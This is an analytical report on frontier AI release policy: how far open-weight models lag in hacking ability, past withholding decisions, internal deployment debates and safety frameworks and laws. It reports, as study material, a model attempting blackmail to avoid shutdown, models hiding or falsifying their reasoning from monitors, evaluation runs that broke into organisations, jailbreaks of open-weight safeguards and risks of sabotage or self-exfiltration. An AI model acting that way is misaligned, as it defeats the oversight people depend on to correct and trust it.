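AISI cautions that its estimate covers only hacking and doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps in closed models. Even a stable lag in months can mean a large difference in ability. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a model six months behind handles tasks less than half as long. For example, CAISI described GLM-5.2 as "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models, in the same summer that AISI put it only four to seven months behind.

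A frontier company can use the lag to estimate how long its capabilities will stay scarce if it keeps the weights to itself. After that, waiting no longer preserves a choice. An open-weight developer needs a different estimate, because withholding its model keeps the capabilities scarce only until another developer publishes one as good. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.3 in August, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash would have overtaken it by late October, at least on Moonshot's hacking test.

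That date also depends on a few companies. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out, so if the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the lag could grow by several months. An estimate based on their past releases can't account for that change.

### Whether one developer's restraint matters

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) argues that freely available models have made it pointless to debate who should have access to Mythos. The intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had just called on organisations to prepare, which Uren reads as an admission that nobody can keep such abilities out of the wrong hands. Later tests by the company Vals lend his argument some support. An open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks in two simulated network attacks, while Daybreak, which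 OpenAI offers only to trusted partners, completed 81% (The Geek, *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*).

Others argue that defenders can do a lot in a few months. AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, when those with access to the best closed models can act before others get the same abilities without safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its restraint paid off. Still, these discoveries would clearly have been worth less if attackers had received the model on the same day.

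Finding a flaw protects users only once the fix reaches them, and publishing the fix before then can help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model worked out what each fix repaired and built attacks on six successive releases, for about $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the visitor's computer. So defenders have to finish distributing their fixes before an open-weight model matches the withheld one, and fix any flaws they find afterwards much faster.

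The two sides disagree about how much protection people can build during the lag, though they could accept the same estimate of its length. The answer varies by field. Four months may be enough to repair a browser that updates itself, but it is probably too short for a hospital to replace old equipment or for a government to prepare for an engineered disease. Withholding a model from the public also achieves more if the developer gives defenders access during the delay, as Anthropic did.

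Safeguards are also part of the disagreement. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, but the same techniques failed against the safeguarded Claude models they tested. A closed model therefore doesn't help attackers as much as an open-weight model with the same ability, so the date the open-weight model arrives matters more.

### What observed attacks show

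Tests and lags show what attackers could do, and there are also reports of actual attacks. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which broke into organisations' systems or put services out of action. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or with AI model access bought from illegal resellers.

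The attackers used ordinary methods. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, their tools search for systems exposed to the internet and try lists of weak passwords. The NCSC said that attackers were mostly exploiting weaknesses that organisations had let accumulate for years, and that AI had made this much faster. Free tools for automated break-ins, such as Artex and Cairn, appeared the same year. UA.News also reports that the FBI had recently warned of hackers using AI penetration-testing tools to launch attacks at unprecedented speed.

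ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the NCSC has observed Russian groups adapting and retraining open-weight models to suit their intelligence needs. This supports testing a model both as released and after further training.

The harm caused by any one release is much harder to estimate. GLM-5.3 came out shortly before the rise began, but Kimi K3 came out in July, the free attack tools were spreading, and the resellers were offering access to hosted models. Nobody receives usage records from a copy that runs on an attacker's own computer, and an attack tool may work with several models. Even if investigators recovered a model from an attacker's server, the attacker might have done nearly as well with another one, in which case the release added little risk.

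Investigators could learn more from attacks that need an ability only one open-weight model has. If criminals had begun turning unshipped Firefox fixes into working exploits soon after August, an obvious explanation would have been that they were using GLM-5.3. The NCSC described no such attacks. It said attackers were not relying on new memory-corruption bugs, or even on known but unpatched flaws. The rise it reported is therefore good evidence that cheap models and tools let people attack on a larger scale, but weak evidence about the more advanced abilities that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. Skilled groups conceal their methods, though, and by November GLM-5.3's weights had been public for only about three months.

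## Release decisions made on incomplete evidence

When a developer decides who may use its model, it has only tests and forecasts, because reports of real attacks arrive months later. Four cases between 2019 and 2026 show how companies acted on this evidence. Nobody can know how these cases would have turned out if the companies had chosen differently. A release without incident may still have been risky, and a model that a company held back may have been harmless. The closest available comparison is a similar model that somebody else handled differently, which exists for GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview.

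### GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it had measured how well the model predicted text and how well it answered questions or summarised articles without training specific to those tasks. The model wrote fluently, but these tests couldn't measure how much it would help someone spread propaganda or spam. OpenAI feared it would help a lot, so it published a small version with 124 million parameters and withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion.

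OpenAI's reasons for withholding the full GPT-2 model were partly about later systems. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right, and argued that AI researchers would eventually need norms about what to publish. It also expected that others could rebuild GPT-2, so it hoped only to gain time to discuss those norms.

In 2019, OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. It couldn't take back any of these releases, but each smaller version gave outsiders something to study before the next. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of text from the different versions. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07, so the last step seemed to add little. A group at Middlebury found that extremists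 could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

In August 2019, two researchers from Brown University published their own model of the same size as the full GPT-2, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. People outside OpenAI therefore had to wait about six months for a comparable model. No wave of machine-written propaganda followed, which suggests that publishing GPT-2 in February would have done little harm. This is weak evidence, though, because such text is hard to recognise.

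The delay probably did little to prevent misuse of GPT-2, but the model's harmlessness matters less if the aim was to practise for more dangerous models. OpenAI offered its successor, GPT-3, only through its own servers, but nobody can tell whether it would have done so without the GPT-2 delay. The episode may also have made later warnings less credible. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic of Anthropic complains that AI companies have been calling their own work dangerous since 2019.

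### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent

By 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic had capability thresholds for help with biological weapons. In February 2025, Anthropic forecast a substantial probability that its next model would need stricter safeguards. It introduced them in May with Claude Opus 4. This was the first model Anthropic placed at the third level of its four-level risk scale, according to Holod's *СМИ* (2025).

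In one of Anthropic's trials, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. The model clearly improved the plans, but the trial didn't test whether anyone could carry them out. Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It acted because it could no longer rule this out, as it had for all its earlier models. (Holod also describes the test in which Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, but the stricter safeguards were a response to the weapons results.)

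Anthropic released the model publicly with filters to block help with weapons and tighter security for its weights. It could relax these measures later if they proved unnecessary. Filters cost money and block some harmless questions, but releasing a dangerous model without them could contribute to many deaths, so even a small probability of danger justified the safeguards.

In July, OpenAI likewise treated ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer, as having reached its High threshold in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. A month earlier, it had forecast that its coming models would reach that threshold.

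Both companies reversed the usual burden of proof by applying the safeguards unless the tests gave enough reassurance. This makes sense if a model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks a capability. But once the available tests are too easy to give that reassurance for any new model, the rule no longer distinguishes a model just past the threshold from one far beyond it.

The precaution was also easy to take because both models stayed on company servers. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without filters of this kind. When OpenAI published gpt-oss that August, it relied on a worst-case test in which the model stayed below the High threshold. If that test had been inconclusive, the equivalent precaution would have been to withhold the weights.

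The best later evidence comes from the Active Site trial that summer, in which beginners with leading models completed laboratory tasks no more often than beginners without them. So models probably help less in practice than one would expect from the good plans they write. The trial was too small to show that the safeguards were unnecessary, and nobody knows how many attacks the filters prevented, if any.

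### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected users through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's ability to build exploits as one of the main reasons for the restriction. In its own tests, Anthropic was most worried that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the components of an attack and then combine those components into a complete one.

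In *What I learned this week*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggests that this jump may not reflect an unusual leap in intelligence, because an attack that chains several flaws together fails if the model can't handle one of them.

Anthropic's system card, its report on the model's tests, also covers chemical and biological weapons and the model's ability to do AI research. Anthropic assessed the model's research ability using set tasks, a staff survey, examples of work where the model fell short of Anthropic's researchers, and a trend in a general capability index.

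AISI tested the model on two simulated networks, The Last Ones (the 32-step attack on a company network) and Cooling Tower (which includes the kind of equipment that controls industrial machinery). The table combines results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* with those AISI published in May, after receiving a newer *checkpoint* (a version of the model saved later in its development).

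| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not completed (16 steps on average) | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts (22 steps on average) | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

AISI had warned against drawing strong conclusions from the first failure on Cooling Tower. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test gave little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. AISI also expected a larger token budget to raise the scores.

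Chance may explain part of the difference between the two versions. A model that completes a task 15% of the time has about a 20% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, and about an 18% chance of succeeding in at least three of ten. The rise from three to six completions of The Last Ones could also be luck, although AISI judged the newer checkpoint to be stronger. Either way, it was clear by May that Mythos Preview could complete Cooling Tower.

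AISI concludes that a later version of the same model can change AISI's estimate of what the best models can do. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested, so a developer that updates a hosted model without renaming it needs to test it again.

The simulated networks were also easier to attack than real ones, because they had no active defenders and the models weren't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. So when Anthropic made its release decision, the tests might have been underestimating the model's ability and overestimating how well it would do against a real target.

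The restriction was easy to reverse because Anthropic could widen access at any time. But Tech Trenches reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost the company much of its lead of several months. The delay let selected defenders search for flaws before attackers had the model, although GLM-5.3 matched Mythos on one test of exploit writing sooner than Anthropic had forecast.

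Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the main argument for thinking Anthropic was too cautious. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. That launch is the closest thing to evidence of what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview widely.

The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.5 came out after the defenders in Project Glasswing had started work, and because equal benchmark scores don't guarantee equal skill at complete attacks. A single launch is also only evidence against a very high risk, and can't distinguish a moderate risk from a negligible one. Anthropic itself later released Claude Mythos 5, which Epoch AI says is modestly better on hacking benchmarks.

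### The debate over keeping models internal

Anthropic's staff had Mythos well before the selected defenders did. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* compares the company's internal and public models using a chart from METR's study of Anthropic. Most employees could use an early version of Mythos from late February, about six weeks before the announcement.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that, by November 2026, many employees no longer believed the companies could release their unreleased models safely. Some wanted to keep future frontier models internal and give outsiders only products built for particular fields, such as science or business. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote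 a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

The sources are anonymous, and Inc. Russia points out that outsiders can't assess the danger while the companies keep the models' characteristics secret.

Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. It also said it might slow down or hold back even when that was costly. OpenAI has not said that keeping a model internal makes it safe either, and it said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. It halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI said in November it had also temporarily stopped training some systems. OpenAI now has a tool,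 Control Room, for watching the computing jobs that models run inside the company and stopping dangerous ones.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that tests just before public release come too late to prevent several kinds of harm. Before then, thieves can steal the model, employees can misuse it, and a model with aims of its own can sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. METR wanted developers to forecast what a model would be able to do before training it, and to test it before widespread internal use at the latest.

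Events in 2026 supported the argument. Mills attributes the break-in at Hugging Face to unreleased models. KTVU reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. In such cases, tests meant to inform a decision about the model's use caused harm themselves.

METR considers training a model less reversible than using it, because a company can stop using the model, but the weights can be stolen for as long as the company has them. That is right about theft, but ending internal use doesn't undo a model's influence on a successor it has already helped build.

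### A waiting period before a model helps build its successor

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies should slow down but not stop. He considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because AI could bring great benefits. One of his proposals concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help to build better AI models. He thinks it would be dangerous to let models build successive generations of models without human involvement or understanding.

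The proposed law would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later frontier models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company may still use the new model for safety and security research during the 14 days, once it confirms the model is safe to use internally. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to study the model.

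Anthropic also postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei described this as a precaution, not a response to a particular security or safety problem. Mynavi News adds that smaller research projects continue, and that Anthropic will postpone the training again if its safeguards aren't ready in January.

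*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI development to estimate how much these measures would slow progress. The table gives the median delays.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

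The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research would continue, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. All the figures are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one, and would prefer a pause in AI research while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown.

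A waiting period is partly meant to slow progress, but it also has option value if the company learns something during it that could change its decision. Fourteen days may be enough to repeat automated tests and read a sample of the model's work, but not to run a study like the Active Site trial, in which participants worked for eight weeks. The longer period would allow such a study if preparations for it were finished before the model was.

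Anthropic's voluntary measures are also hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see when training starts. It does accept that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its stock-market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The exemption for safety research is a bigger problem, because Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. For example, Mynavi News reports that the company is revising its training environments and data to improve alignment. Such work could easily make the next model more capable too.

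Amodei proposes letting independent evaluators into the companies with roughly the same access as employees, and requiring testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. However, thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators all the access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

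### Whether public release should come first

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the waiting period but wants the public to have access to the model throughout. No company could use a model to build its successor until it had been publicly available for at least 90 days. Companies could still take time to add safeguards before release. A week earlier, Brinton proposed a simpler rule that companies could use only publicly released models in their own research.

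Patel argues that building a successor is the most dangerous use of a model, so a company that doesn't trust a model enough to release it has even less reason to trust it with that work. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, they probably can't catch one planting flaws in its successor's training data either. Patel also expects companies to end up keeping their best models internal, because preparing a model for the public takes effort that could go into building the next one, and each release may provoke a stronger public reaction.

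In a leaked letter that Patel cites, an investor estimates that Anthropic itself now accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year. If that is right, Anthropic depends less on outside users than it did.

Patel's argument is strongest for a model that deceives the people monitoring it. Such a model is unsafe with the public and worse in the laboratory, where it could affect every later model. The argument is weaker for a model that does whatever it is told. That model is dangerous if one of its millions of users wants to make a weapon, but a small group of trustworthy researchers may be able to use it safely. A company could therefore honestly consider a model fit for internal use but not for release.

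Both problems seem to be present. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse weren't strong enough. Weak safeguards alone don't rule out careful internal use. But the hidden reasoning that Mills's sources described is the kind of fault that should also stop a company from using a model to build its successor.

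Patel and the companies could agree that a corrupted successor would be far worse than misuse by the public and still disagree about which step should come first, because the answer also depends on how likely each harm is. Suppose, for illustration, that public access through a company's servers has a 5% chance of causing 100 units of harm, and that using the same model to build its successor has a 1% chance of causing 5,000. The expected harm is 5 from public access and 50 from internal use, so internal use is the more dangerous step even though it is less likely to go wrong. If better checks cut its chance of going wrong to 0.05%, its expected harm would fall to 2.5, and public access would become the more dangerous step.

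Public use might also reveal little about how a model behaves when it builds its successor. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, found Patel's essay very convincing overall but doubted that 90 days without trouble would be strong evidence of safety for AI research. Like Lifland, AdamYedidia would prefer to stop progress at the frontier altogether. Patel also says it might be sensible for a released model to refuse advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals can't use it for their own recursive self-improvement. In that case, 90 days of public use wouldn't test the model on the work that worries Patel most.

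Public release also helps competitors, who can train their own models on the released model's output. In *What I learned this week*, Patel guessed that capturing most of a frontier model's value might take a trillion tokens of its output, which would cost about $25 million at the price of Claude Opus 4.6. Patel had no idea whether a trillion was the right number. Even if the true cost is several times higher, a large company could afford it. If that company then published the weights of the model it trained, nobody could recall them, even if the original developer withdrew its own model.

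A company might solve part of the problem by giving outside evaluators access to the model during the waiting period, including for the AI research that a public version would refuse to do. This would test the relevant behaviour and give competitors far less material to copy. But it would not achieve Patel's other aims of letting the public see how capable the models have become and preventing the leading company from being the only one able to use them.

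## What company frameworks and laws require

The leading developers have published frameworks that link test results to safeguards, and laws in California and the European Union now impose similar duties. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company frameworks served as a foundation for those laws. Most of the rules rely on tests of existing models. Few require a forecast, and hardly any treat publishing a model's weights separately.

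### How a safety buffer works

Models improve between tests, and testing takes time. A safety buffer therefore provides early warning only if the company tests often and sets the trigger for action well below the dangerous level.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in *effective compute* and aimed for a sixfold buffer (Anthropic, 2023). Effective compute is roughly the computing power it would take to train an equally good model without any improvement in methods.

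Suppose a model falls just short of the trigger in one test. By the next test, its effective compute may have grown almost fourfold. That test shows that the model has passed the trigger, and the dangerous level is still a factor of 1.5 away (6 ÷ 4). This margin has to cover training that continues during the tests and any ability the testers miss. It could easily be too small, since Barnett and Thiergart cite research in which improvements made after training brought models up to the level of much larger ones.

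The buffer is also used up sooner when progress is fast. In a later version of the policy, Anthropic gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that pace, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months, and the final 1.5-fold increase takes about two. If progress were twice as fast, both periods would be half as long.

Anthropic added two precautions against weak elicitation. It tested every three months even if effective compute had not grown fourfold, because better tools and fine-tuning can improve a model without more compute. It also set a low threshold for its test of autonomous ability. A model reached the threshold by passing half the tasks, each of which would take an expert two to eight hours, and one success in ten tries counted as a pass. Anthropic reasoned that a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved to succeed far more often.

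If a model already in use turned out to be more capable than tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and add safeguards. A company that had published the model's weights could do neither, so its safety buffer would have to cover any capabilities outsiders might add for as long as they use the model, not just the gains expected before the next test.

### When the warning comes late

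A buffer works only if a detectable warning ability appears before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart object that the warning ability may appear too late, or at the same time as the dangerous ability. These are different problems, because more frequent testing helps if the gap between the two abilities is small, but not if a single cause, such as a better elicitation method, produces both at once.

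Barnett and Thiergart concede the best reply, which is that a company doesn't strictly need a warning sign to prevent misuse. If it tests the finished model thoroughly, it can find the dangerous ability directly and decide not to release the model. A sudden jump in ability is then not yet a disaster, provided nobody steals the weights. However, this reply doesn't cover abilities that outsiders bring out after release, or harm that a model with aims of its own causes before release.

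OpenAI's experience with Astra in 2026 supports both sides. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that tests from the previous few days had shown large advances. The company could no longer rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached its framework's highest level for hacking, Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. The public therefore had only 25 days' warning, which came from tests of the dangerous model itself, not a weaker predecessor. But the tests did find the ability before OpenAI released the model.

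Warnings can also come too early. In 2024 Anthropic decided that the level of autonomy it had chosen as a trigger for stronger safeguards didn't justify them, and made it a trigger only for further tests. A company that sets its triggers low has to expect some false alarms, and each false alarm is a reason to raise the trigger.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has replaced most of the numbers in its original *Responsible Scaling Policy* with judgement. The table compares the first version with those of 2025 and 2026. The 2026 version took effect in July and builds on a complete rewrite from February.

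| | September 2023 | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Tests after a fourfold rise, or six months of better elicitation | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analysis of much more capable models |
| Forecasts | Internal forecasts before each training run | Informal forecasts of elicitation and of results in the next round of tests | Whether competitors will soon have a highly capable model |
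| Margin for elicitation | Sixfold buffer, and improvements costing up to 1% of training | Headroom for methods available to a moderately resourced group | No fixed margin |
| Published weights | Safeguards might be unable to pass the required tests | Same warning | No separate rule |

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer and the 1% figure in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. In a review of the policy's first year, posted on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported that its practice had fallen short. The tests in one field had not been designed to establish the buffer, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as choosing the best of several answers. One round finished three days late, and Anthropic found that testing every three months left too little time to improve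 the tests.

So the company had promised a margin that it couldn't measure. Removing the number was honest, but left outsiders with less to check. The 2025 version partly made up for this by requiring the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4.

The 2025 version also required Anthropic to account for the possibility that someone would steal a model, or fine-tune it through the company's own products, in the months after testing. A company that publishes weights would have to account for the same possibilities over years. Anthropic admitted that their effects were very difficult to estimate even over months.

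Anthropic originally promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, whatever other companies did. In February 2026 it rewrote its framework to separate what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

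Anthropic's two remaining firm commitments to delay both depend on competitors. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a "highly capable" model like its own, or if it has strong evidence that all such competitors have strong safety measures that it doesn't yet match. Whether Anthropic has to wait can therefore depend on a forecast of its competitors' progress. Leading companies are often only months apart, so clear evidence that no competitor is close will be hard to find. Anthropic says it may also pause in other circumstances, and in November it did decide to postpone training.

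Whether a model counts as highly capable is hard to establish too. One sign is a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent speed-up doesn't show whether this has happened, because it uses a different baseline and its confidence interval runs from well below a doubling to well above one.

The timetable also becomes less adequate if progress speeds up. At twice the pace in Anthropic's example, effective compute would grow ninefold in six months, more than the old buffer allowed. The extra analysis of much more capable models is meant to cover such cases, but it works only if Anthropic notices the jump.

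Anthropic has also changed its position on marginal risk. In 2023 it refused to count other companies' models in the baseline because doing so could start a race to the bottom. It can now justify going ahead partly by citing the risk that others already pose. If it relies heavily on that argument, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report.

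The 2026 version addresses one irreversible step, internal use. One of its thresholds covers models that could carry out sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds" of a later catastrophe, for example by manipulating how their successors are trained. It does not address publishing model weights in this way, although Anthropic recommends that developers guard against harm from stolen weights, and a developer that took this recommendation seriously could hardly publish the same weights.

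### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties the tests more closely to the kind of release. Testers try to find everything the expected attackers could get out of the model, using its highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model, as the company did with gpt-oss.

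Under OpenAI's framework, publishing the weights of an existing model can require a new assessment if the old one no longer applies. The framework lists three ways to show that malicious users can't cause severe harm: the model reliably refuses, monitors catch abuse, or only trusted people have access. None of these works once anyone can download the weights and retrain the model. The framework therefore seems to rule out publishing the weights of a model at the High threshold, although OpenAI doesn't state this as a rule.

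One possible exception is that OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first conclude that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change, and it must remain more protective than the other developer. That last condition would be difficult to meet if OpenAI published its model's weights.

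OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model. It promises to take this uncertainty into account but doesn't specify a safety margin. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch objects that the whole point of these evaluations is to set an upper bound. The objection is fair for deployment decisions, which need an upper bound. To get one, OpenAI has to add an estimate of what the tests missed, and outsiders can't see how it does this.

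Forecasts have a limited role in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI starts preparing safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and a model that is forecast to reach the Critical threshold needs protection during development. The framework doesn't specify how to make these forecasts or how far ahead they should extend.

Fortune (2025) reported another criticism from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who pointed out that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Under the framework, a fine-tuned version of a model below High ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to expect it to be significantly more capable. If OpenAI misjudges a version, it can still correct the mistake while the model is only on its own servers, but not after the weights are published.

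OpenAI has proposed capability thresholds for the whole industry. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, which is calculated from a model's loss in predicting text. Perplexity, like training loss, is easier to forecast than particular abilities such as hacking, so a perplexity threshold would still need to be combined with tests of those abilities.

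### Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum

In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, Google DeepMind also aimed to test at fixed intervals, after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. A company that tests at sixfold intervals needs a buffer larger than sixfold, because otherwise a model could go from just below the trigger to the dangerous level between tests. The 2025 revision instead described "early warning" tests with an alert threshold, meant to show when a model might become dangerous before the next round of tests.

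Google DeepMind's framework calls for testing models with scaffolds and other additions, to approximate what people will build with them. Its rules on weights mainly address theft. Google DeepMind reasons that anyone who obtains the weights may be able to remove the safeguards, which is just as true of someone who downloads the weights legally.

The Frontier Model Forum advises its members to consider how reversible a deployment is when scheduling tests. If a company can withdraw a model, it may be able to finish some slower studies during a limited launch. Before publishing weights, it has to finish every study that could change that decision.

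Reversibility also affects which tests are useful. The Forum describes *relative* assessments, which compare a new model with one the company has already judged safe. If the older model was safe only because of its safeguards, the comparison doesn't help a company decide whether to release open weights. A *bottleneck* assessment is more suitable for that decision. It checks whether a model removes a specific obstacle to causing harm, such as a beginner's lack of laboratory skill, and can show that the obstacle would remain even if the model were widely shared. In a third kind, *threat simulation*, people attempt a large part of the harmful task with and without the model. The Active Site trial measured something similar.

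### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with a very large amount of computing power. The Act exempts open-source models from some of its other rules, but not from these duties. Developers can sign a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply.

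Of the rules considered here, the code comes closest to requiring what an irreversible decision needs. Signatories must define levels of risk, at least partly by what a model can do, and decide in advance which levels are acceptable. They must then leave a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after testing, abilities that the tests failed to bring out, and safeguards that people get around.

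Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of their models has reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. Regulators can use this forecast to see when to expect problems from a developer's next models, but it doesn't cover what outsiders will be able to do with a model that is already published, so the safety margin has to allow for that.

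The code gives no figure for the margin, so each developer chooses its own. Anthropic's experience suggests that regulators would have had trouble justifying a number. Still, a developer that publishes weights and allows for only a few months of improvement would struggle to argue that its margin suited the release.

One provision does treat published weights differently. It requires signatories to protect a model's weights from theft until they publish or delete them, but exempts models less capable than one people can already download. This exemption is based on marginal risk, which makes sense for security because guarding a model achieves little when a more capable one is freely available.

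### American laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. They must also review their assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. They choose the thresholds and tests themselves. The law requires no capability forecast or safety margin, although its definition of catastrophic risk covers only foreseeable risks, and judging what is foreseeable involves some prediction.

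SB 53 therefore makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but the company can still change the promise. It must publish any materially changed framework with a justification. Under this law, a company could have abandoned a sixfold buffer if it had published the new framework and explained why.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An audit could reveal that a company's tests didn't measure what its framework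 promised. The public learned that this was true of Anthropic's buffer only because Anthropic disclosed it.

Congress is considering a national version of the three state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that a discussion draft closely tracks them. The FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan bill, would go further. Developers' frameworks would have to cover, among other things, thresholds for catastrophic risk, the security of model weights, and decisions about release and internal use (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). A federal official would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks and rules for licensing independent verifiers. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte says the bill would cover only the handful of companies developing the most powerful models.

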